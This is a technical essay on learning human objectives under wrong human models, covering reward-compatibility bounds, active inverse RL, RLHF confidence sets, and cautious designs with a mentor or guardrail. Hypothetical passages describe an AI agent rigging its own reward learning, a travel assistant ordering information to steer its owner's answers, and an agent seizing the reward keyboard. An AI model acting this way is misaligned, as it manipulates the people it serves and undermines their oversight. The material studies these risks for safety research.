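For example, suppose a person spends each day at home or by the sea, and chooses every morning whether to stay or take the train to the other place. Each day's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Consider two candidate objectives:

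- "Sea" gives 0.85 for each day that ends by the sea.
- "Train" gives 8.5 for each trip to the sea, −8.5 for each trip home, and nothing for staying put.

The table shows the long-run value of each choice if the person chooses optimally afterwards:

| Where the person is | Choice | Value under "sea" | Value under "train" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | Go to the sea | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Home | Stay | 7.65 | 7.65 |
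| Sea | Stay | 8.5 | 0 |
| Sea | Go home | 7.65 | −0.85 |

In both places, both candidates assign the sea option a value 0.85 higher than the alternative, so under the logit model both imply that the person picks it with probability 0.7. Their likelihood ratio therefore stays at exactly 1, however many days of data are collected. Any elimination rule that depends only on the evidence treats them alike, so a rule that discards the true candidate with probability at most δ also discards the false one with probability at most δ.

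The difference between these rewards is called potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds

0.9 · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over time these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't affect any decision. Here Φ is 0 at home and 8.5 by the sea.

The candidates can still predict different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose a closed line forces the outbound train to turn round and bring its passengers home. Someone by the sea who wants to be there should stay, while someone who values the outward trip should go home and board that train every day. Under each candidate, the corresponding choice has a probability of more than 99%, so observing one morning's choice is enough to discard the wrong candidate.

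### Feasible sets and reward compatibility

The set of all rewards that fit the behaviour under a given human model is called the feasible set. For a person who acts optimally, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it as the set of rewards r for which

J^E(r) = J*(r),

where J^E(r) is the expected total reward of the person's behaviour and J*(r) is the highest total that any behaviour could earn. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to this set, because it makes all behaviour optimal. But "sea" doesn't belong if the person chooses the sea on only 70% of days.

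Reward compatibility replaces this yes-or-no condition with the size of the gap, J*(r) − J^E(r). If the person who chooses the sea 70% of the time starts from home, the gap is 2.55 under both "sea" and "train". Under "home", a candidate that gives 0.85 for each day at home, the gap is 5.95. If the learner knows the person's gap under the correct reward is at most 3, it can rule out "home" and keep the other two.

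Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set becomes impractical when there are very many possible situations, even if a short list of known features describes the environment. Their algorithms instead check whether a given reward is compatible enough. The table gives the order of the number of samples they need to learn how the environment responds to actions, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors:

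| Setting | Samples needed |
| --- | --- |
| Few situations, and the learner can explore | H³SA(S + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Many situations described by d features, and the learner can explore | H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Few situations and a fixed dataset | H⁴ ln(1/δ)(S + ln(1/δ)) / (ε² d_min) |

H is the number of steps in each run, S the number of situations, A the number of actions, ε the accuracy and δ the failure probability. The last row also depends on d_min, which is smaller when the data cover some situations poorly. With 100 situations, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the first bound by only about 6%, while halving ε quadruples it. The bounds are the same for optimal and suboptimal people if the learner knows the range of their suboptimality.

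The learner still has to act while several rewards remain feasible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, discuss a rule that minimises the largest loss over the feasible set. Because the set contains arbitrarily large rewards, this loss is infinite unless the learner limits their size, for example to between −1 and 1. They object that the effect of choosing one limit over another is unclear, and that the rule can be too conservative and hard to compute.

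### Choosing environments that separate rewards

A learner that can change the environment can look for cases like the closed line. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that picks one environment from a fixed list in each round and watches an expert act in it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to estimate the weights.

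The learner first cycles through the whole list of environments until it has a reliable estimate of the reward. From then on, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It also keeps an ellipsoidal confidence set for the reward weights, which is narrow where the demonstrations have been informative and wide elsewhere. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true weights in every later round up to a planned end, as far as the listed environments can reveal them. The loss from acting on the estimated reward then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are on the list. Some error may remain permanently in environments outside the list.

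Villin and colleagues tested the method in simulated environments with 20 situations and five actions. After 100 demonstrations in ten training environments, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 new ones. The table shows the averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100, for training environments that differed from each other to varying degrees:

| Method | Largest loss |
| --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
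| Warm-up, then active choice | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the list | 19.6 |
| One training environment | 24.4 |

In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good.

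The best-performing version skips the warm-up that the confidence guarantee requires. The exact length required depends on the unknown reward, and the computable bound is very loose, so Villin and colleagues set the warm-up to a third of the demonstrations. The results therefore show that choosing environments saves data, but they don't test the guarantee. The experts were also simulated and followed the assumed human model exactly.

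### How a wrong human model eliminates the true objective

Suppose the travel assistant's owner wants a night's sleep on every trip. When a question shows times in a foreign time zone, the owner converts them the wrong way and, 70% of the time, picks the option that ruins the night. The assistant assumes that the owner's answers match the true objective 70% of the time on every question. One of the assistant's candidate objectives is "sleep at home, overnight flights abroad", which disagrees with the true objective only on the time-zone questions.

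On each of these questions, the e-value against the true objective is multiplied by 7/3 with probability 0.7 and by 3/7 with probability 0.3. If the human model were right, these probabilities would be the other way round and the mean factor would be 1. Now it is

0.7 · 7/3 + 0.3 · 3/7 = 1.76,

so the expected e-value grows exponentially. After 20 such questions, a typical result is 14 answers for the rival and six for the truth, which gives an e-value of (7/3)^8, or about 880.

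Lowering δ only delays the elimination:

| δ | Lead the rival needs | Average number of time-zone questions before elimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 22.5 |
| 0.000001 | 17 | 42.5 |

In every row, the assistant eventually eliminates the true objective with probability 1. With a fixed batch of 17 time-zone questions and the earlier rule of discarding candidates with eight or fewer matches, it still discards the true objective with probability 96%, instead of the intended 5% or less. Other questions don't help, because both candidates predict the same answers to them.

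### How large an error a small mistake can cause

The owner's mistake is large, but in theory much smaller mistakes can also lead to the wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows this for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles. A person could behave almost exactly as the human model predicts in every situation, and the best-fitting reward could still be far from the true one. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, a case that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider unlikely in practice.

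They also prove a positive result. If the log-probability of each action curves downward by at least a fixed amount c as the reward parameters vary, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between the human model and the person's behaviour).

A better human model then guarantees a smaller bound on the reward error. In simulated grids and a Moon-landing game, the error shrank as the human model improved. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early, and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward error fell again as the assumed human model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy.

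Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order. Under any human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, rewards almost 1 apart can produce nearly identical behaviour. For example, the logit model predicts that someone who slightly prefers the sea chooses it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers home chooses the sea 49.9% of the time. These two people rank the options in opposite orders, though neither would lose much if the learner mistook one for the other.

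Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a reward at least 0.5 away from the truth. In the train example, suppose Φ is 1,000 by the sea instead of 8.5. Potential shaping then turns "sea" into an objective that gives 900.85 for a trip to the sea, −1,000 for a trip home and −99.15 for each day spent staying by the sea. With a discount factor of 0.9, these numbers cancel and the person chooses the sea 70% of the time. With a factor of 0.91, they no longer cancel, and the same person chooses home more than 99.9% of the time. A learner that assumes 0.9 and bets on a candidate favouring home would almost certainly eliminate the true objective within four days.

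This objective is contrived, and a list of plausible objectives might leave it out. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for large terms that cancel. This may explain some of their better results. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but point out that the restricted list must still contain the true reward.

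Some errors in the model of the human are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a learner with the wrong assumption about how random a person's choices are can still recover the correct ranking of policies, because it infers the right reward multiplied by a constant. This helps an elimination test only if the list of candidate objectives includes such rescaled versions of the true objective.

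Villin and colleagues also consider an expert whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. Their confidence set then converges on that nearby reward, and the learned reward has an extra loss proportional to the expert's own loss. More demonstrations do not remove this extra loss.

### An empty surviving set as an alarm

An empty surviving set would be a warning, but it is unlikely in the time-zone example. If a tenth of the questions involve time zones, the true objective matches 66% of all answers, while the rival matches 70%, the rate the human model predicts. The rival therefore survives with probability at least 1 − δ, and if it survives, the assistant gets no warning.

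Without this candidate on the list, the alarm would still sound eventually, but only after the roughly 800 answers needed to distinguish 66% from 70%. Adding candidates makes the list more likely to contain the true objective, but it also raises the chance that a false candidate fits the person's mistakes and keeps the alarm from sounding.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, recommend a similar alarm for robots. If a person does something that the robot thought impossible, the robot should return to a safe baseline policy. This works only if the baseline is safe, and the alarm won't go off if the robot is wrong about the person's options but still considers their choice possible. In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both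 packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of wrong assumption about which options a person considered. The median loss was zero for each kind, but the average varied because of occasional large failures. In a separate example, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, and it learned a badly wrong reward.

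### Wider human models and weaker evidence

The assistant could handle time-zone mistakes the way it handled unknown accuracy rates, by pairing each objective with several models of the owner, including one in which the owner misreads time zones. This protects the true objective from being ruled out. However, "always wants sleep, misreads time zones" and "wants overnight flights abroad, reads time zones correctly" predict the same answers, so the assistant can never tell them apart with these questions.

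The problem is general, because a learner cannot infer both a reward and a model of the human from one dataset merely by favouring simple explanations (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018, cited in Skalse and Abate). The assistant needs a different kind of evidence, such as answers to the same questions with all times converted to the owner's time zone.

The assistant can also allow for a limited share of arbitrary answers without modelling their cause. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) develops tests of this kind. If up to 10% of answers may be arbitrary, the true objective can mismatch up to 37% of the answers on average instead of 30%. To account for this, the assistant can multiply the e-value by 0.63/0.37, or 1.70, for each mismatch and divide it by 1.70 for each match.

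The assistant could also discount the evidence by raising every likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 1/2, each answer changes the e-value by a factor of √(7/3), or 1.53. In general, a test that uses a factor x stays valid as long as the probability of a mismatch is at most 1/(1 + x). The table applies this to a wrong candidate that disagrees with the true one on every question, at δ = 0.05:

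| Test | Factor per answer | Mismatch rate it tolerates | Average answers to remove the wrong candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 2.33 | 30% | 10 |
| Up to 10% arbitrary answers | 1.70 | 37% | 15 |
| Square root of the likelihoods | 1.53 | 39.6% | 20 |

The last two tests tolerate occasional lapses, with moderate drawbacks, but both still wrongly eliminate the true objective because of the time-zone questions. The mismatch rate on those questions is 70%, and the tolerated rate is always below 50% because x is greater than 1. Weaker evidence only delays the elimination from ten such questions to 15 or 20. Only time-zone questions distinguish these two candidates, though they may be just a tenth of the total.

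The assistant also has to know what share of the answers may be arbitrary. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that how hard it is to construct a valid set depends critically on whether this share is known. If it is unknown, the set must allow for errors even when the data contain none, which can make it unnecessarily wide. Park and colleagues' method for keeping the best of several wrong candidates doesn't avoid this problem. As *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) points out, that method protects the candidate that best fits the contaminated data, which may not be the true one.

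### Confidence sets in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fits a reward model to pairwise comparisons under the logit model, then trains a language model to produce answers with high rewards. Some methods keep a set of plausible reward models instead of only the best fit. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) builds such a set around the best-fitting reward, with a parameter that controls its size. It then trains the language model to beat a reference model by as much as possible under the least favourable reward in the set.

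This is a worst-case choice applied to the improvement over the reference model. Comparisons can't reveal whether the same amount has been added to the reward of every answer to a prompt, but measuring the improvement cancels that amount. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) links its training penalty to a similar worst-case choice, assuming a linear reward. A system that only has to pick one of several finished answers can use the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), which chooses the answer whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. That bound is exact only in the limit of large samples.

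The choice of prompts matters too. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct a problem in which N − 1 prompts all reveal the same part of the reward and one prompt depends on another part. A learner that samples T prompts at random has a probability of at least 1 − 2T/N of missing the unusual prompt and seeing only consistent answers, which is at least 90% with 10,000 prompts and 500 comparisons. When this happens, the best fit to those answers gets the unusual prompt wrong.

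The proposed method queries the prompt and pair of answers about which the confidence set leaves the most uncertainty. Its worst loss over all prompts falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. In tests with two small language models, GPT-2 and gemma-2b, it outperformed random sampling.

These guarantees also depend on the human model, and real comparisons can violate the logit model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. The example divides the answers into two groups. A statistic computed from the true preferences favours one group, but with unlimited data the best-fitting rewards favour the other on average. A confidence set that narrows around this fit would make the learner more certain of a misleading reward.

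Preferences are also hard to identify when people disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to identify the different types of preferences in a group of annotators. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

### Learners that influence their own evidence

E-processes let the assistant choose its questions freely only while the model of the human is correct. An assistant that can influence the human's answers may make that model wrong, and may have a reason to do so.

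In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends. Becoming a banker would earn 10 points if the goal is to be a banker, and becoming a doctor would earn 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child maximises reward by asking the mother. The child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer, so asking isn't really learning.

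Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected value of the reward function it will learn. An agent with a riggable process may even take actions certain to lower its score under every reward function it is considering, just to influence what it learns.

An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable in this sense. Suppose, for example, that a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it aims to lose. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A stricter condition, called uninfluenceability, prevents this by making the reward depend only on facts about the environment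 that the agent can discover but not change.

The travel assistant could influence its evidence through the order in which it presents information. Suppose that "low price" is the easiest objective to satisfy, and that listing prices first makes the owner pick the cheaper option 70% of the time, whatever the owner wants. If the human model ignores this effect, an average of about ten questions that separate "low price" from the true objective is enough to eliminate the true one. If the model includes the effect, both candidates predict the same answers, so these questions provide no evidence. The assistant has less reason to ask such questions if it gains nothing when an easier objective survives and chooses questions only for how well they separate the candidates.

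## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and the cautious imitator

Even when a system is unlikely to rule out the true hypothesis, it still needs a way to choose actions while several hypotheses remain. Two idealised designs use a caution rule and a mentor, a trusted person or policy that the system can ask to choose an action. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that compares world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that compares policies the mentor might be following. Neither design tests candidate objectives.

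### World-models, a worst-case choice and a mentor

The pessimistic agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite, and gives each a prior probability. The predictions of a world-model may depend on everything that has happened so far, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter assume that the list contains the true model. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, ranks the models, and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a share β, such as 95%.
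2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected future reward across these models is highest. This lowest value is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of 0.

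The agent never permanently deletes a model, because it rebuilds its set of models at every step. But it may do something irreversible while an important model is missing from the set.

### The theorem and the doomsday twin

Let E be an event that an action can cause immediately, such as deleting a company's only backup. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never chooses an action that makes E happen for the first time. Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its prior. The constant c_E is the prior of a particular false model, which one might call the doomsday twin, divided by w(μ). The designers don't have to describe E or know that it is bad. They only need a list rich enough to include models that can check whether E has happened.

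The doomsday twin makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and from then on it predicts a reward of 0 forever. The proof has four steps:

- Until E happens, no evidence can separate the twin from μ, so the twin's posterior is always c_E times that of μ.
- The prior of μ divided by its posterior is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the posterior of μ ever falls to (1 − β)/c_E with probability at most (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).
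- If it never does, the twin's posterior stays above 1 − β. The models outside the top set have a total posterior below 1 − β, so the twin must be inside.
- Any policy that is about to cause E earns 0 according to the twin, so its pessimistic value is 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the mentor acts.

The agent's safety therefore depends on keeping a false hypothesis. In the train example, no amount of data could separate two rewards, which was a problem, but here the same kind of ambiguity helps by keeping the twin in the set.

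One value of β also covers many events without a correction for their number. Cohen and Hutter state the theorem for a single event, but the extension to many events follows from their proof. The proof can fail only if the posterior of μ falls too low. If the posterior stays high enough for the event whose twin has the lowest prior, it is high enough for all the others. Covering many events still makes this requirement stricter, because the twins' priors can't add up to more than 1. With a million different events, at least one twin has a prior of one in a million or less.

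The guarantee applies to good and bad events alike. If a travel assistant built this way has never booked a train, one twin predicts disaster after the first train booking. The mentor has to book a train before the assistant can rule this out.

### How close to 1 β must be

The product c_E · w(μ) is simply the twin's prior. For a failure probability of at most 5%, 1 − β can therefore be at most 5% of that prior:

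| Prior of the true model | Twin's prior relative to it (c_E) | Largest permitted 1 − β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/1,000 | 0.000025 |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.00000005 |
| 2^−900 | 2^−100 | about 5 × 10^−303 |

The last row might come from a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, if the true model takes 900 bits and describing E takes another 100. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This could move the agent from the second row to the first, but it raises only w(μ), because evidence that does not involve E leaves c_E unchanged.

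A β this close to 1 requires a lot of help from the mentor. Suppose, for example, that for each step t there is a twin which predicts that all rewards stop at that step, whatever the agent does, and which is 1/t² times as probable as the true model, whose posterior has reached one third. If the twin for step t is in the set at that step, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the mentor must act. The next reward refutes that twin, but not the one for step t + 1. The agent can leave out the twin for step t only once that twin and all the later ones have a total posterior below 1 − β. This total is about 1/(3t), so the mentor has to choose every action until about step 6.7 million with the β in the second row, and for about 7 × 10^301 steps with the β in the last row. The paper does not give these figures. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*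 (2020), Cohen confirms that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act.

### What the agent achieves in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0. A model that keeps mispredicting the results of the agent's actions eventually loses its probability. The remaining models correctly predict the results of the agent's policy, so the policy's pessimistic value approaches its real value. If the mentor still seemed likely to do better, the agent would keep asking and would learn where the mentor's actions lead. The proof requires real rewards to stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent eventually stops assigning every policy a pessimistic value of 0.

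The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

This example also shows a gap in the safety theorem. An observer who sees only the choices will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is not fair, which is an unprecedented event. If β is close enough to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent's earlier choices can therefore bring an event so close that one ordinary choice by the mentor causes it. Cohen points out in the post that "taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is an event that happens immediately, so the theorem can cover it. But checking for that event may be too complex for any model on the list.

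The safety theorem holds for the agent's whole lifetime, but the performance results hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the agent will take to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that general environments contain traps, which make regret bounds (limits on total losses compared with the best policy) impossible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under narrower assumptions, an agent with a mentor can learn both safely and effectively.

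Nobody could run the agent as defined except with a very simple list of models, because it has to update every model and plan against the worst of them. Cohen's post adds that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much more capable than a human, and that a practical approximation might lose the guarantee. One possible approximation would use an adversary to search for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Small experiments provide some encouraging evidence. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes an approximate version of the agent, trained by a team that Cohen mentored. The agent became more capable than the mentor it asked for help, avoided unsafe outcomes with high probability and eventually stopped asking.

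In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests reducing the drawbacks of pessimism by applying it only to certain questions, such as whether the system is currently lying.

### The cautious imitator

The 2022 design is an imitator that uses no rewards. It tries to choose each action with the same probability as a demonstrator, who also serves as its mentor. It has a list of possible policies, which must include the demonstrator's, and it updates their probabilities only when the demonstrator chooses an action.

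The imitator ranks the policies by posterior probability. It keeps a policy if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of all policies ranked at or above it. (Here α is a threshold, not an error rate.) For example, with α = 5%, four policies and a choice between options A and B:

| Policy | Posterior | Total down to this policy | Share of that total | Kept? | Chance of picking A |
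| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60% | 60% | 100% | Yes | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 90% | 33% | Yes | 60% |
| Third | 8% | 98% | 8.2% | Yes | 40% |
| Fourth | 2% | 100% | 2% | No | 10% |

The imitator picks each option with the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it, which is 40% for A and 30% for B. It asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. If the fourth policy were also in the set, the lowest probability for A would be 10%, and the imitator would ask 60% of the time.

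If the set of plausible policies contains the demonstrator's policy, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. If even one policy in the set gives an action zero probability, the imitator won't take that action on its own. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a similar principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

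The retention theorem limits the risk of losing the demonstrator's policy. If its prior is w, then with probability at least

1 − α/w,

the set contains it at every step. The proof again uses the ratio of prior to posterior. A policy with a posterior above α is always in the set, because the total it is compared with can't exceed 1. The true policy's posterior ever falls to α with probability at most α/w. To keep the probability of losing the true policy at or below δ, the designer can therefore set α = δw.

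The second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and A the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

A · α^−3 · (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, θ must shrink towards 0, although the imitator may still ask infinitely many times. Cohen and colleagues also show that the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) times the cube root of the bound on the sum. For 1,000 equally likely policies, two actions and δ = 0.05, the bound on the sum is about 3.8 × 10^17. Until t reaches that number, the limit on questions is higher than t, so it doesn't rule out asking at every step. If α falls in proportion to w, halving the prior makes the bound on the sum about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and think better bounds may exist.

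Another theorem shows that events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, as long as the set keeps the demonstrator's policy. This bound is also very loose. In the same example with 1,000 steps, it drops below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about e^−73,000,000.

### Half a million policies and three fussy clients

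In a simulation, the imitator needed far less help than these bounds allow. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients who sometimes ask for a restaurant. For each request, she tells a colleague whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each client and feature, her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible policies.

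A client quits if some other set of these probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^−14 and ran 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. The imitator asked for help 487 ± 53 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients make a request in three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests. If all policies start equally likely, the retention theorem implies at most about a 5 in a billion chance of ever losing the true one. The bound on the sum of θ³ is 2 × 10^50, although the actual sum can't exceed the expected number of questions.

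Such a small α makes the imitator very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the most probable policy chose a certain combination of features for the second client 22% of the time, while another policy chose it only 11% of the time. Given the evidence, the second policy had about a one in four million chance of being right about this client, but it was still in the set, so the imitator used 11%.

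This was a favourable test because the policies handle ordinary requests differently, so a few dozen answers can tell most of them apart. A policy that matches the demonstrator until a rare and dangerous moment would be much harder to rule out.

### Hypotheses that go wrong one at a time

A commenter on Cohen's forum post about the imitator, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), described a case of this kind. There are N equally likely hypotheses about a person, one of which is right, and N dangerous decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one wrong hypothesis objects to the right action. The system can't tell which disagreement matters, so it has to ask all N times. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1 divided by the prior of the true hypothesis, whereas repeatedly halving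 the list of hypotheses would take only about log N questions. Cohen agreed that the proven bound is even worse than that proportional growth.

Cohen replied that real evidence rarely eliminates hypotheses one at a time. At least at first, probably half or more of the models that start out more probable than the true one would mispredict an ordinary observation. After that, the outcome depends on how probable the true model is compared with models that deliberately mispredict at chosen moments.

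Another commenter sketched a method based on this ratio, for a predictable person with two options. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least p and that dangerous hypotheses have a total prior of at most m. The system acts alone if the hypotheses that favour one option outweigh the rest by more than m, or if no remaining hypothesis favours the other option. Otherwise it asks the person. Each answer removes about half of the remaining weight at first, and at least one hypothesis later on, so the system asks roughly log(1/m) + m/p questions in total. With m = 1% and p = one in a million, this is about 10,000 questions instead of up to a million. The first commenter accepted this for predictable people, but thought there was a significant chance that m/p is 2^100 or more.

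The imitator's designers also have to choose α without knowing the prior of the true policy. The travel assistant avoided this problem by comparing each candidate's posterior with its own prior, but that rule could make the imitator ask forever if the list of candidates is unlimited. For every step t, the list can include a policy that copies the demonstrator until t and then does something different. The rule keeps this policy until t if it keeps the true policy, because both predict the demonstrator's choices equally well. At t the two policies disagree, and the imitator has to ask. A fixed α eventually removes such policies because their priors are so low, although no evidence counts against them. The pessimistic agent's β does the same to the twins that predict the end of all rewards. With such a rich list, both systems can act alone only by ignoring some hypotheses that the evidence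 has not refuted. If the prior of the true hypothesis is too low, the retention guarantees do not ensure that the system keeps it.

### From world-models and policies to objectives

The retention proofs also apply to candidate objectives, because they only require each hypothesis to assign probabilities to the evidence, and a candidate objective does this when combined with a human model. The counterpart of the doomsday twin is an objective that matches the true one except that it gives the lowest possible value to any outcome in which E happens. If the system has never asked about anything involving E, the two objectives predict the same answers, so the twin is kept whenever the true objective is, provided the system compares each objective's posterior with that objective's prior. A system that chooses by the worst case will then avoid E as long as some other action has a higher worst-case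 value. This could protect a robot whose designer forgot about lava, provided its list includes an objective that penalises lava.

A value learner can rule out such a twin more easily than the pessimistic agent, by asking the person about E instead of waiting for E to happen. But people may misjudge events they have never experienced. The worst-case choice is also harder to define for a value learner. The pessimistic agent's rewards have a fixed minimum of 0, while candidate objectives have no natural common scale, so the designers have to choose one.

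The pessimistic agent observes its rewards directly, so it doesn't need a human model to interpret them. However, those rewards may not reflect what people want. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent with two hypotheses about whether its reward is the operators' satisfaction or whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent might benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set would expect the seizure to displease the operators, so it would assign that action a low pessimistic value. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

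The imitator doesn't need to infer what people want from what they do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. But an imitator also copies people's mistakes. If the owner misreads foreign time zones and picks flights that ruin their sleep 70% of the time, a successful imitator will do the same. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* suggests that other approaches to alignment also have to solve imitation implicitly, by building a model of the person's preferences. In the time-zone case, however, a system would need to know more than the owner's preferences to imitate the owner, and it could imitate the owner's choices without learning that they want to sleep.

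## Bengio and colleagues' guardrail based on the most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail checks another agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look too risky, whereas the pessimistic agent and the cautious imitator choose their own actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues designed a guardrail that blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2024, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025).

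Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The committee's average forecast of harm can be far too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest forecast can't be lower than the correct member's. But if the committee has expelled that member, even the highest remaining forecast may be too low.

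A theory assigns probabilities to observations and a probability of harm to each action in each situation. The developers don't have to define harm, but they need data that carries information about it. Theories can also disagree about what counts as harm, so in value learning a theory could include a candidate objective and a model of the human.

### Independent data

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the true theory is on the list, and that no two theories make the same predictions. The posterior of the true theory then tends to 1, so from some point on it is the most probable theory. The guardrail selects the theory with the highest value of

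(posterior probability) · (predicted probability of harm).

From that point on, the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. Let p* and h* be the true theory's posterior probability and harm prediction, and let p and h be the selected theory's. The true theory is the most probable, so p*·h ≥ p·h. The selected theory has the highest product, so p·h ≥ p*·h*. Together these give p*·h ≥ p*·h*, and dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*.

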